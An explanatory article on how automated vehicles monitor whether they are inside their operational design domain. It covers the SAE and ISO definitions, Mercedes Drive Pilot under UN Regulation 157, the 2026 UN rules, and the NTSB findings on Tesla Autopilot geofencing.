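# How automated systems monitor whether they are inside their operational design domain

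## What an operational design domain is and what a monitor has to decide

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a self-driving shuttle, these might be the roads of one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The idea began with road vehicles, but Europe's aviation safety agency now applies nearly the same definition to machine-learning components in aircraft (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). A system with a limited ODD needs a way to check, during the drive or flight, that the conditions still hold. The ODD monitor is the part of the running system, on board or remote, that makes this judgement.

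SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the standard definition for cars. Its ODD conditions include weather, place and time of day, along with characteristics of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A driving automation feature has only one ODD, however many conditions make it up, and works as designed only when all of them hold, so a single failed condition puts the vehicle outside its ODD. A manufacturer may set some limits for reasons of revenue or risk management rather than because of what the technology can do. For example, a robotaxi that goes one street beyond a commercial boundary has left its ODD but may be in no danger.

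ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including lanes, road edges, surfaces, signs and junctions, as well as traffic lights and movable bridges, even though these change state. Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

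*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a short example in which the system may operate on motorways, where the law prohibits pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. A real ODD would be much longer, but these three statements show most of the difficulties. The main one is how the vehicle will find out whether the statements are true. ISO's standard excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions from its scope, so a manufacturer can write a complete ODD in the standard format without stating how the vehicle will check any of them.

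### Who has to notice

An ODD exit is the moment when at least one ODD condition stops holding. The level of automation determines who or what is responsible for noticing it.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. SAE International also leaves it to the driver to determine whether using the system is appropriate, so the driver is responsible for noticing when the car leaves its operational design domain. Under the UN rules for such systems, which EUR-Lex publishes for the European Union, the system assists the driver but does not replace them, and the driver remains responsible for control. A Level 2 car may still run its own checks, but the driver is supposed to be watching in case they fail.

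At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its ODD, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. The system has to determine whether an ODD limit is approaching and, if so, issue a request to take over, then keep driving for at least several seconds. French traffic law, as the transport directorate DGITM (2022) summarizes it, requires the request both when the conditions of use have ended and when the system anticipates that they probably will. The person only has to be receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm. Someone can become aware of the alarm without having monitored it. The person should likewise notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, but has no duty to notice that the lane markings are fading, so the monitor has to detect that without a human backup.

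At Level 4, the system must also carry out the response itself, bringing the vehicle to a stable stop that SAE calls a minimal risk condition, and the passenger may be asleep throughout. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a typical human driver can, so it has no ODD limits to monitor. Rules for the higher levels are only now becoming international law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulation on automated driving systems. Under the treaty notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

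Under a note in SAE's definition of the ODD, a brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as an exit, because the automated system "determines when such a change in conditions requires fallback performance". SAE gives a sensible example, in which a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch without them and continues by using its map and the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, it issues a request to intervene. But if the system decides what counts as an exit, it can never miss one, and nobody can measure how good its monitor is. The condition itself therefore has to include the tolerance, for instance "lane lines visible, or hidden for no more than two seconds". An outsider can then use a recording of the drive to check whether the system was right.

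### Membership in a set

Shakeri's paper puts the monitor's task in exact terms. Describe the surroundings by attributes, each with a set D of possible values. In the motorway example the road type is one of motorway, regional or rural; the presence of a pedestrian is true or false; the speed is a real number. The operational domain (OD) is every possible combination:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, joined by "and":

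Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed ≤ 60 km/h)

The ODD is the subset of OD for which Spec is true. Call the combination of values at the vehicle's present time and place the current operational domain, COD. Monitoring is then a membership test:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

A computer can evaluate that line in microseconds, but obtaining COD is hard. Shakeri defines monitoring as a test on the current domain "measured by an AV's sensors", so the monitor works on an estimate, ĉ, of the true state, c. Safety depends on whether c lies in the ODD, but the monitor checks ĉ, and the equivalence above does not guarantee that the two agree.

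Shakeri lists several reasons why they may not. A vehicle may have no sensor for some attribute, such as smoke. Every measurement has an error. Most methods of measurement also lack standards, even for whether to treat an object on the road as a point or as a disc with some radius. The specification can also leave out an attribute, and under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, every value of that attribute is then allowed. The three-line motorway ODD does not mention fog, so a monitor that reports "inside" in dense fog is correct, and the problem can only be fixed by changing the specification.

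The pedestrian condition, as stated in words, concerns roads where the law prohibits pedestrians, which a map can record. The symbolic version requires that no pedestrian be present at a given place and moment, which the vehicle can learn only by detecting people. Although the two versions read almost alike, they need different monitors, which fail in different ways.

### Looked up, measured, inferred

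The system can look up some conditions. A map gives the road type, the clock and the date give daylight, and a weather service gives the forecast for the next valley. These lookups have the advantage of not depending on the vehicle's cameras, but they do depend on the age of the record and on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, since even a perfect map gives the wrong answer if the system checks the wrong spot. The simplest example is a geofence, a boundary on a map that the system checks against that estimated position. A live weather service also needs a data link. If the ODD requires connectivity, losing the link takes the vehicle outside the ODD and also prevents the system from checking the service for rain.

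Other conditions have a dedicated sensor, such as a thermometer, a rain sensor on the windscreen or a wheel-speed sensor. Each does one thing and can be tested thoroughly, but most measure conditions only at the vehicle. A thermometer in the bumper measures the air temperature there, so it can't detect ice on a bridge ahead.

The system must infer everything else by running software on data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It infers, for example, whether the lane lines are visible, whether a shape is a pedestrian, and whether the grey patch at the bottom of a dip is wet asphalt or half a metre of water. For conditions that lie some way ahead and change too fast for any map, inference is often the only option. It is also the method most vulnerable to the conditions it is supposed to report. If a camera checks in fog that no pedestrian is present, the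 detector finds nobody because the image shows hardly anything, and the monitor counts the requirement as met even if someone is there. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one condition disables both the system and its monitor.

A monitor can check many conditions in more than one way. A forecast, a windscreen sensor and a camera can all supply evidence of rain, and because they go wrong for different reasons, disagreement between them is informative. It is less clear what the monitor should report when they disagree. Shakeri's membership test has only two outcomes. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, adds a third, "unknown", for when an observer with access to only part of the state can't conclude either that a property holds or that it fails.

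Bollig's examples also show that more computing power will not always turn "unknown" into an answer. In them, a system normally emits the signal p at every step, and an error may occur that the observer cannot detect directly. In one version, the signal changes to r two steps after the error, so the observer learns of it after a short, fixed delay. In another, the signal stays at p forever, so runs with and without the error look identical and no monitor can tell them apart. In a third, the signal always changes to r eventually, but this can take any number of steps, so detection is certain but cannot be guaranteed within a given time. Black ice is a rough equivalent on the road. If it looks like wet asphalt to every sensor, the vehicle gets its first evidence when a tyre slips, which may be a hundred metres on or at the next bend.

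### Conditions, sensors and coping

People who build or describe monitors often treat three separate questions as one: whether the outside world meets the stated conditions, whether the sensors work, and whether the system is performing adequately. The third question is about performance alone, whatever the state of the world or the equipment.

The answers can easily differ. If mud covers a camera's lens on a dry motorway at noon, the camera is useless even though every condition of the ODD is met. An object detector can also fail on an oddly shaped trailer in perfect weather with clean lenses. Conversely, a car doing 62 km/h on an empty motorway has left Shakeri's ODD but is still driving well. Dario and colleagues say more generally that performance may decline outside the ODD without causing a safety problem, and that a monitor that checks only the stated conditions can miss a learned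 model's failures when those conditions are met.

The standards also distinguish between these questions. SAE International has separate terms for monitoring the driving environment, the vehicle's performance and the automation's own performance. It defines a system failure as a malfunction, which is different from an ODD exit. ISO reserves a wider term, operational design conditions, for lists that add the vehicle's internal state to the ODD.

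Sensor self-diagnosis checks whether a system's sensors are blocked, blinded, misaligned or broken. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input differs from the data that trained a learned model. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, treat it as at best a rough proxy for whether the model will err. Either technique can supply evidence about the ODD. A camera that suddenly loses contrast may be dirty or in fog, and which one it is hardly matters for the decision to slow down. But a passed sensor check is no evidence that the road ahead is dry, and a monitor that checks only its equipment will miss a flood that its sensors recorded in detail.

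### Errors and the time budget

A monitor can be wrong in two directions. A missed exit is an ODD exit that the monitor does not report, or reports too late for anyone to act on. A false alarm is a reported exit when the conditions still hold. Timing gets its own measure: the detection delay is the time between the exit, or its first observable sign, and the monitor's report. How much delay is tolerable follows from a simple inequality:

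time until exit > detection delay + time needed to respond

Here the time until exit starts at the first observable sign. For example, a motorway system faster than Shakeri's might have an ODD that excludes fog. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a fog bank comes into sensor range 250 m ahead, it will reach the fog in 10 seconds. If the monitor needs 3 seconds to confirm that the grey patch is fog, 7 seconds and 175 m remain for the response.

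Whether 7 seconds is enough depends on who responds. If a Level 3 driver needs 8 seconds to put down a phone, look up and take the wheel, the car enters the fog under automation. That is a missed exit, even though the monitor detected the fog correctly. A Level 4 system could brake to a halt within the 175 m at a gentle 1.8 m/s², but a stationary car in a motorway lane at the edge of a fog bank is also a hazard, and reaching the shoulder takes longer. At 20 m/s the same fog bank is 12.5 seconds away, and the driver who needs 8 seconds has 9.5 instead of 7. It can therefore help to slow down when fog is only suspected, before the monitor has confirmed it.

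The obvious remedy is to cut the 3 seconds, but that would cause more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor checks once a second and that each check has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking clear air for fog. Acting on a single check would produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three positive checks in a row would reduce that to about one in 280 hours if the errors were independent. They seldom are, because low sun that causes an error in one image will still be there for the next. The same rule also makes real fog harder to confirm. If each check detects fog 90% of the time, three in a row will detect it only 73% of the time. Hysteresis, which sets a stricter limit for resuming than for stopping, keeps a noisy reading from switching the system on and off, but it does not improve the first detection.

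Earlier information helps with the other side of the inequality. CEDR, the conference of European road directors, observes that the sooner a system has this information, the more ways it can respond, from changing speed to changing route. If a weather service reports the fog ten minutes ahead, a 3-second confirmation does not matter. When the warning is short, the system needs a rule for choosing between continuing and a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* derives thresholds for braking capacity and "time to safety" for this choice.

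When a cloudburst starts directly overhead, the vehicle leaves its ODD without warning, and no monitor can respond before it does. SAE International allows a system to operate outside its ODD for a while as it carries out its fallback. For that to be safe, designers have to set the ODD's rain limit below what the vehicle can handle, so that it can still drive through the rain while the system detects the exit and responds.

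## Mercedes Drive Pilot and the rules for a motorway system

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system for slow, heavy motorway traffic, which Mercedes-Benz offered in the S-Class and the electric EQS. Germany's motor transport authority approved it in December 2021 under UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping. It was the first Level 3 system to meet those rules, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Conditionally automated driving* (2021), and at first it could drive at up to 60 km/h on 13,191 km of German motorway. The person behind the wheel could read or watch a film while the system drove, so the car itself had to detect when it was about to leave its ODD.

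*Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (Mercedes-Benz, 2023) describes most of that ODD. The text of this safety report dates from February 2019, three years before the first sale, and the company reserved the right to change the design in the meantime. According to the report, Drive Pilot checks its own systems, the route and the surroundings. If all the conditions are met, it offers to drive, and the driver decides whether to accept. If a condition later stops being met, the car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it brakes to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on.

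### Condition by condition

California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted Drive Pilot on certain highways, in daylight, at speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h), but excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads (California DMV, 2023). Mercedes set its own conditions too, including lane markings that the car can detect and no tunnels or toll booths.

| Condition | Where the answer can come from | Kind of check |
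|---|---|---|
| Approved motorway section | High-definition map and the car's position | Looked up |
| No tunnels, toll booths or traffic lights | The same map | Looked up |
| No roadworks | Map updates, plus sensors on the spot | Looked up and inferred |
| Speed | Wheel-speed sensors | Measured |
| Moderate to heavy traffic | Radar, lidar and cameras | Inferred |
| Visible lane markings | Cameras | Inferred |
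| Daylight | Clock and position, or a light sensor | Looked up or measured |
| No heavy rain, no very wet road | Moisture sensor in the wheel arch | Measured |
| No heavy fog | Drop in the performance of the other sensors | Inferred |
| No ice | Thermometer and moisture sensor | Temperature measured, ice inferred |

Mercedes leaves every tunnel, toll booth and traffic light out of the permitted area on the map in advance, so the car can check all the permanent conditions with a single comparison of its position and the map. Because this check depends on the position, the car works it out in two independent ways. It uses satellite navigation with live corrections, and it compares signs, poles and guardrails stored in the map with those that the sensors detect. Fog and glare can't change what the map contains, but errors in the map or the position can still make the check give the wrong result.

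Roadworks are harder to monitor because they move. The map receives updates about them over a data link (Mercedes-Benz, 2022), but it may not yet show a site set up ten minutes ago, in which case the sensors have to recognise it. Whether the system can drive through roadworks can also change during a car's life. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) offered the owners of 114 cars new software that made the system available in more situations, "including certain construction zones". A monitor still using the old conditions would have reported exits from the operational design domain at sites where the updated system could drive.

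The car can always stay within the speed limit because it controls its own speed and measures it with duplicated sensors. But when a jam clears and other traffic accelerates to 120 km/h, a car holding 60 is in the way. The condition that matters is therefore traffic density, which the car has to infer from the vehicles it detects.

Using a map as a backup for lane markings can interfere with monitoring. Cameras in the door mirrors detect the markings, and when these become hard to see, the car relies on the map for a while, as in SAE's example. In HERE Technologies' *Mercedes-Benz VP Automated Driving* (2024), an interview published by the map's supplier, Georges Massing of Mercedes compared the map to an extra sensor that helps where the camera sees poorly, for instance at night or in snow. This helps with steering, but the combined picture of the road stays complete even when the camera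 detects no lines, so a monitor that checked only that picture would miss the loss. It has to check the camera's data before the map fills the gaps. Mercedes treats the two separately, so a prolonged loss of lane-marking data triggers a takeover request even though the map still shows the lane.

None of the sensors Mercedes lists (radar, lidar, cameras, a road moisture sensor, ultrasonic sensors and microphones) measures fog directly. Instead, the car continuously monitors the performance of its sensors and treats a decline as a sign that the surroundings are interfering. This arrangement is the most exposed to common-cause failure.

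The car can still estimate visibility if it has a record of what it should be detecting, and the landmarks in the map provide one. If the cameras usually detect a particular motorway sign at 150 m but today detect it only at 60 m, the car has a rough measurement of visibility. Mercedes describes the comparison with landmarks as a way of fixing the car's position, but the same data could also be used to estimate visibility. On a stretch without landmarks, an empty road and a foggy one may look much the same to a camera.

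A second clue comes from comparing sensors that work on different physical principles. Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT* (2022) describes using such sensors to corroborate one another. Cameras and lidar both depend on light, which fog weakens, while radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog largely unhindered. If the radar tracks a lorry ahead that the camera doesn't detect, the disagreement is evidence that the camera may be impaired. Agreement between camera and lidar is much weaker evidence that both are working, at least in fog, because fog can impair both at once.

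California's permit excludes heavy fog, heavy rain and weather "determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT". Like SAE's allowance for brief changes, the last exclusion leaves the system to determine when it has left its operational design domain. "Heavy" is also imprecise, since the department's announcement gives no figure in millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility.

If the rule refers to sunrise and sunset, daylight has an exact legal meaning, and the car can look up both times from the date and its position. The result will still be "day" when a thundercloud darkens the road at noon. A light sensor would detect that darkness, but it would also indicate night for two seconds under every bridge.

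Mercedes lists icing among the reasons Drive Pilot will refuse to activate, but a thermometer can only show that ice is possible. A cautious designer would set the temperature limit a few degrees above freezing and accept that on cold mornings the system will refuse to activate on many dry, safe roads.

For wet roads, by contrast, the car has a dedicated moisture sensor in the wheel arch, where the tyre throws up spray. The sensor keeps working when low sun blinds the camera but, like other dedicated sensors, it can't detect conditions ahead. It also needs readings over time to distinguish a puddle left by a burst pipe from the start of an hour's rain, because both wet the sensor equally at first.

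### Telling a puddle from prolonged rain

Engineers use two settings to keep the system from repeatedly stopping and resuming. Dwell time is how long a reading must stay past a limit before the system acts on it. Hysteresis makes the limit for resuming stricter than the limit for stopping, which helps when readings hover near the limit.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the sensor reports wetness once a second on a scale from 0 (dry) to 1 (soaked). The system stops when the reading has stayed above 0.6 for 5 seconds. It becomes available again only when the reading has stayed below 0.4 for 60 seconds. A timer starts when the reading crosses a limit and resets if the reading crosses back. In this trace, the car hits a puddle at second 2, and rain begins at about second 5.

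| Second | Wetness | Single limit of 0.6, no dwell time | Above 0.6 for 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | drive | drive |
| 2–3 | 0.75, 0.70 | **stop** | drive, timer running |
| 4–5 | 0.35, 0.55 | drive | drive, timer back to zero |
| 6 | 0.62 | **stop** | drive, timer running |
| 7 | 0.58 | drive | drive, timer back to zero |
| 8 | 0.64 | **stop** | drive, timer running |
| 9 | 0.59 | drive | drive, timer back to zero |
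| 10–14 | 0.66 to 0.71 | **stop** | drive, timer running |
| 15 | 0.70 | stop | **stop** |

With a single limit, the system stops four times in ten seconds, once for the puddle and three times for the same rain. With the dwell time, it stops only once, for the rain, but it reacts later. The rain first pushes the reading above 0.6 at second 6, and the system reacts at second 15. Five of those nine seconds are the dwell time, and the other four are added because noise keeps resetting the timer. At 60 km/h, the car covers 150 m in nine seconds.

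When the rain ends, the reading falls through 0.6 at second 600, reaches 0.4 at second 640 and stays below it. With the single limit, the system would have become available at second 600. Under the stricter rule, it becomes available at second 700, after the car has covered another 1.7 km. The lower limit accounts for 40 seconds of the delay and the dwell time for 60. If spray from a passing lorry pushes the reading above 0.4 at second 690, the count starts again and the driver waits at least another minute.

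Dwell time and the gap between the thresholds guard against different kinds of noise. Dwell time removes short spikes, but it does little about a reading that drifts between 0.55 and 0.65 and spends twenty seconds on each side of 0.6, because each period outlasts a five-second timer. The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 handles that case, since a reading of 0.55 never counts as dry.

A designer can make up for the delay by lowering the stop limit. If wetness rises by 0.02 a second as rain sets in, a limit of 0.5 starts the timer five seconds earlier than a limit of 0.6, which offsets the dwell time. But a road that stays damp at 0.55 all morning then puts the car outside its permitted conditions, although it could have coped. The long wait should come before resuming, because a late return only deprives the driver of a few minutes of reading, while a late stop leaves the car driving in conditions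 it was not built for.

### Planned and unplanned exits under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 confines automated lane keeping to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The amended text that MarkLines publishes requires the active system to "manage all situations including failures". Later amendments raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h.

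The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. The system must also detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for instance by slowing the car or not activating. The request to take over is called a transition demand, and its timing depends on whether the event that triggers it could have been predicted.

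A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit where the route leaves the permitted road. The transition demand must come early enough that, if the driver never responds, the car can complete its emergency stop before it reaches the event. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins the stop, except after a severe failure, and its braking should not exceed 4 m/s². At 60 km/h the car covers 167 m in those ten seconds and needs another 35 m to stop, so the demand must come at least 200 m before the exit, or about 350 m at 95 km/h. Few sensors can reliably detect an exit that far ahead through traffic, but a map can give its location kilometres in advance.

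An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen at some point but whose timing can't be known in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle and missing lane markings. The system has to demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects such an event. Most of Drive Pilot's measured and inferred conditions fall into this group, and they can leave too little time for a handover. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the sensors to reach at least 46 m ahead. That is enough to brake for a stationary object, but the car covers the distance in under three seconds and the driver is allowed ten seconds to take over.

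So the car will often enter the rain or the roadworks while the system is still driving. Mercedes allowed for this in its design rules, which require Drive Pilot never to rely on the driver to deal with an urgent hazard and to keep avoiding collisions until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. This works only if the ODD limits leave enough margin for the system to keep driving safely after the car crosses them.

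Two details of the rule affect the choice of dwell time. First, once a transition demand has begun, it may end only when the driver takes over or the emergency stop starts. The car can't withdraw the demand if the supposed rain turns out to be a puddle, so any filtering has to happen beforehand. Second, the ten seconds start with the demand, even if the rain started earlier. A monitor that takes nine seconds to recognise rain and one that takes two can both issue the demand on detection, but at 60 km/h the car with the slower monitor travels 117 m further on wet motorway before the demand. The timing rule doesn't cover this difference, so the approval authority has to find it in the manufacturer's documents and tests.

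### What changes with the 2026 regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that makes vehicle rules adopted a much broader framework of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The objection period for No. 185 opened with a United Nations notice in July and runs until the end of January 2027.

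The two regulations treat the ODD differently. Under Regulation 157, in the wording that DGITM quotes, the manufacturer defines its operating conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". The authorities had already limited use to motorways with barriers and set a top speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives the new framework's definition of the ODD as "The conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate." This definition sets no outer boundary, so the same rules can cover a motorway pilot and a robotaxi without a steering wheel.

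With such variety, a single test would make little sense. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the alternative, called a safety case, as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News adds that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data. In theory, this is a gain for ODD monitoring, because records from thousands of cars could show how late the monitors usually detect an exit from the ODD, while a type-approval test examines only a few exits on a chosen day.

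The drawback is the loss of definite numbers, and the first requests for change are largely about them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted amendments on handing over to the driver in September 2026. One addresses the lack of a clear definition of when a system-initiated handover begins. The sponsors want to establish that an early notice to get ready does not start the procedure. Regulation 157's ten seconds may be arbitrary, but they have a clear starting point, and without one nobody can measure whether a driver had enough time.

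Under another of the amendments, a system that depends on a human fallback would have to bring the vehicle to a safe state itself, without attempting a handover, if an unplanned exit left too little time for one. The sponsors argue that an unprepared driver can't safely take control. This is stricter than requiring the system to issue the demand when it detects the exit, and the monitor would have to estimate how long the conditions will last as well as whether they hold now. It could calculate the time to a map boundary by dividing distance by speed, but it would need a forecast to estimate when a rain front will arrive.

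The guidance that accompanies the regulations is also still a draft, which the forum expects to adopt in March 2027. A July 2026 proposal would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the passage on operating outside the ODD. The new wording suits weather better, because weather can take a vehicle outside its ODD without anyone breaking a rule. A proposed diagram in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* adds an "Available" state, in which no feature is driving yet but the system may be checking whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, as Drive Pilot does before it offers to drive.

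Britain has listed open questions about what should happen after a car leaves its ODD, including whether the feature should switch off and what the car should record. The working group that starts its second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026 also plans to discuss how ODDs are described, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Until then, a manufacturer can probably still give "heavy rain" as a limit and let its engineers choose the numerical threshold.

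A paper from Japan in the same series describes a problem with newer systems, which use one AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. These systems depend less on high-definition maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. The problem would have mattered less for Drive Pilot, because most of its dependable checks came from its map. A car without a map has to infer the tunnel and the end of the motorway from its sensors, so exits from the operational design domain that used to be planned become unplanned.

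### Why Mercedes stopped offering it

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class in 2026. Dnistran reported in January, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, that the company had scrapped the system temporarily. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* confirmed that the new German model no longer offers Level 3. In April, S&P Global (2026) expected the revised EQS to lose it too.

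Mercedes told WardsAuto that the pause was due to the regulatory environment in the United States, where approval proceeds state by state, and to the system's value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds rising costs and changes among suppliers. Neither account mentions a safety problem. S&P Global reports that the German Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that buyers found the systems were of limited use and regularly switched themselves off. Raising Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h was not enough of an improvement. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, and its head of development said in March that demand was too low to make such systems profitable.

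Regular deactivation is partly a result of careful monitoring. Each condition in the ODD adds a reason to hand back control, and cautious limits or long dwell times make the handovers more frequent or the waits longer. A buyer can't tell a justified exit from a false alarm, and has to take over driving in either case. The monitoring isn't solely to blame, since a system confined to daytime traffic jams would have been hard to sell even with perfect sensors. But manufacturers are clearly under commercial pressure to reduce exits, which they can do either by building a more capable car or by making the monitor less strict.

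Mercedes has for now replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which works in far more places. It handles city streets and heavy traffic and changes lanes by itself. But because it is a Level 2 system, the driver is again responsible for noticing when the car leaves the ODD.

The company still plans a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). At that speed, the car would travel about 525 m during the ten seconds and the emergency stop in Regulation 157. A rain filter that needs nine seconds, like the one in the example, would add another 325 m before the demand begins.

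## Map-based geofences on roads and in the air

Drive Pilot's most dependable checks relied on its map. A much simpler Level 2 system can run the same kind of check, since most new cars have satellite positioning and a road database. Manufacturers have disagreed for a decade about whether a failed check should stop the driver from using the system.

General Motors' Super Cruise, introduced on the Cadillac CT6 in 2017, steers hands-free only on roads in a map that the company built by scanning highways with lidar. At first the map held only divided highways with entry and exit ramps. In 2022 GM began adding undivided highways, where only paint separates the two directions of traffic. The value of the geofence depends on how carefully GM chooses the roads.

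Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer, which worked wherever the car detected lane markings. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on limited-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses, but the software did not enforce this restriction.

### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across US-27A near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) in clear weather. The highway has two lanes each way and a wide median, but also junctions and private driveways, and Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic.

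The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can only recommend changes, found that the car already had information about the road type. The car combined its satellite position, commercial road data and the speed signs its camera read, and Autopilot used the result to limit speed. Autopilot treated US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. An earlier road on the same trip had no central divider, so Autopilot limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. Where it could not determine the speed limit, it capped the cruising speed at 45 mph. But the driver could activate Autopilot on all of these roads.

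Strictly confining Autopilot to Tesla's "preferred" roads would not have helped, because the system would still have been available on US-27A. A central divider protects against head-on collisions, but the danger at Williston came from the side. The monitor needed instead to check whether the road had limited access.

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, to develop a way to verify those safeguards. Tesla had meanwhile made the timing of its hands-off-wheel warnings depend on the type of road, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate markings.

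A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019. A Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling at 69 mph on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a lorry crossed in front of it from a farm's private driveway. The car went under the trailer, killing the car's driver. According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), the five-mile stretch of road where the crash happened has about 34 junctions and driveways. At 69 mph, a car passes one every eight seconds on average.

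In both cases the NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. In its Delray Beach report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB also listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method.

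### Who chooses the road

Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017) reported that Tesla would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers to stay attentive. Tesla later argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", as quoted in NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

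SAE International does leave that choice to the Level 2 driver, as Tesla says, but its taxonomy also treats a Level 2 feature as having a limited ODD, as the NTSB pointed out. The limit still exists when the driver is responsible for respecting it, and that responsibility is no reason to leave out a check that the car can easily run. Tesla's argument also depends on drivers knowing that the choice is theirs. When NHTSA opened a later investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, it noted that the drivers may not have known this.

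A better argument for Tesla's design is that a hard fence also disables the system on roads where it might help an attentive driver. The two Florida crashes can't settle whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes on those roads, but they do show what happens when the driver isn't attentive. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

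NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would use its enforcement powers if a system "did not perform as designed". That test would not cover Williston, where Autopilot performed as designed on a road for which its designers had not intended it. By 2021 the NTSB rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to its recommendation as acceptable, and Tesla's as unacceptable. That October, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk to press for action, according to AP's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

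In an investigation that began with collisions between Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. Under pressure from the agency, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its US fleet, for a software update in December 2023. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but its regulatory filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), states that the company designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it operates together with a separate city-streets feature.

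The update made alerts more prominent, simplified switching the system on and off, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks for drivers who used Autosteer "outside controlled access highways". The car still allowed this use, but it used information about the road to supervise the driver more closely.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It listed 20 crashes and asked about use "in environments the system is not designed for". Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure whether the update worked.

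The question is becoming less relevant for Tesla's new cars. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company stopped including Autosteer as standard on the Model 3 and Model Y in North America. Buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because that system also drives on city streets, road type is no longer part of the dispute, but visibility, which Tesla monitors with its cameras, still is.

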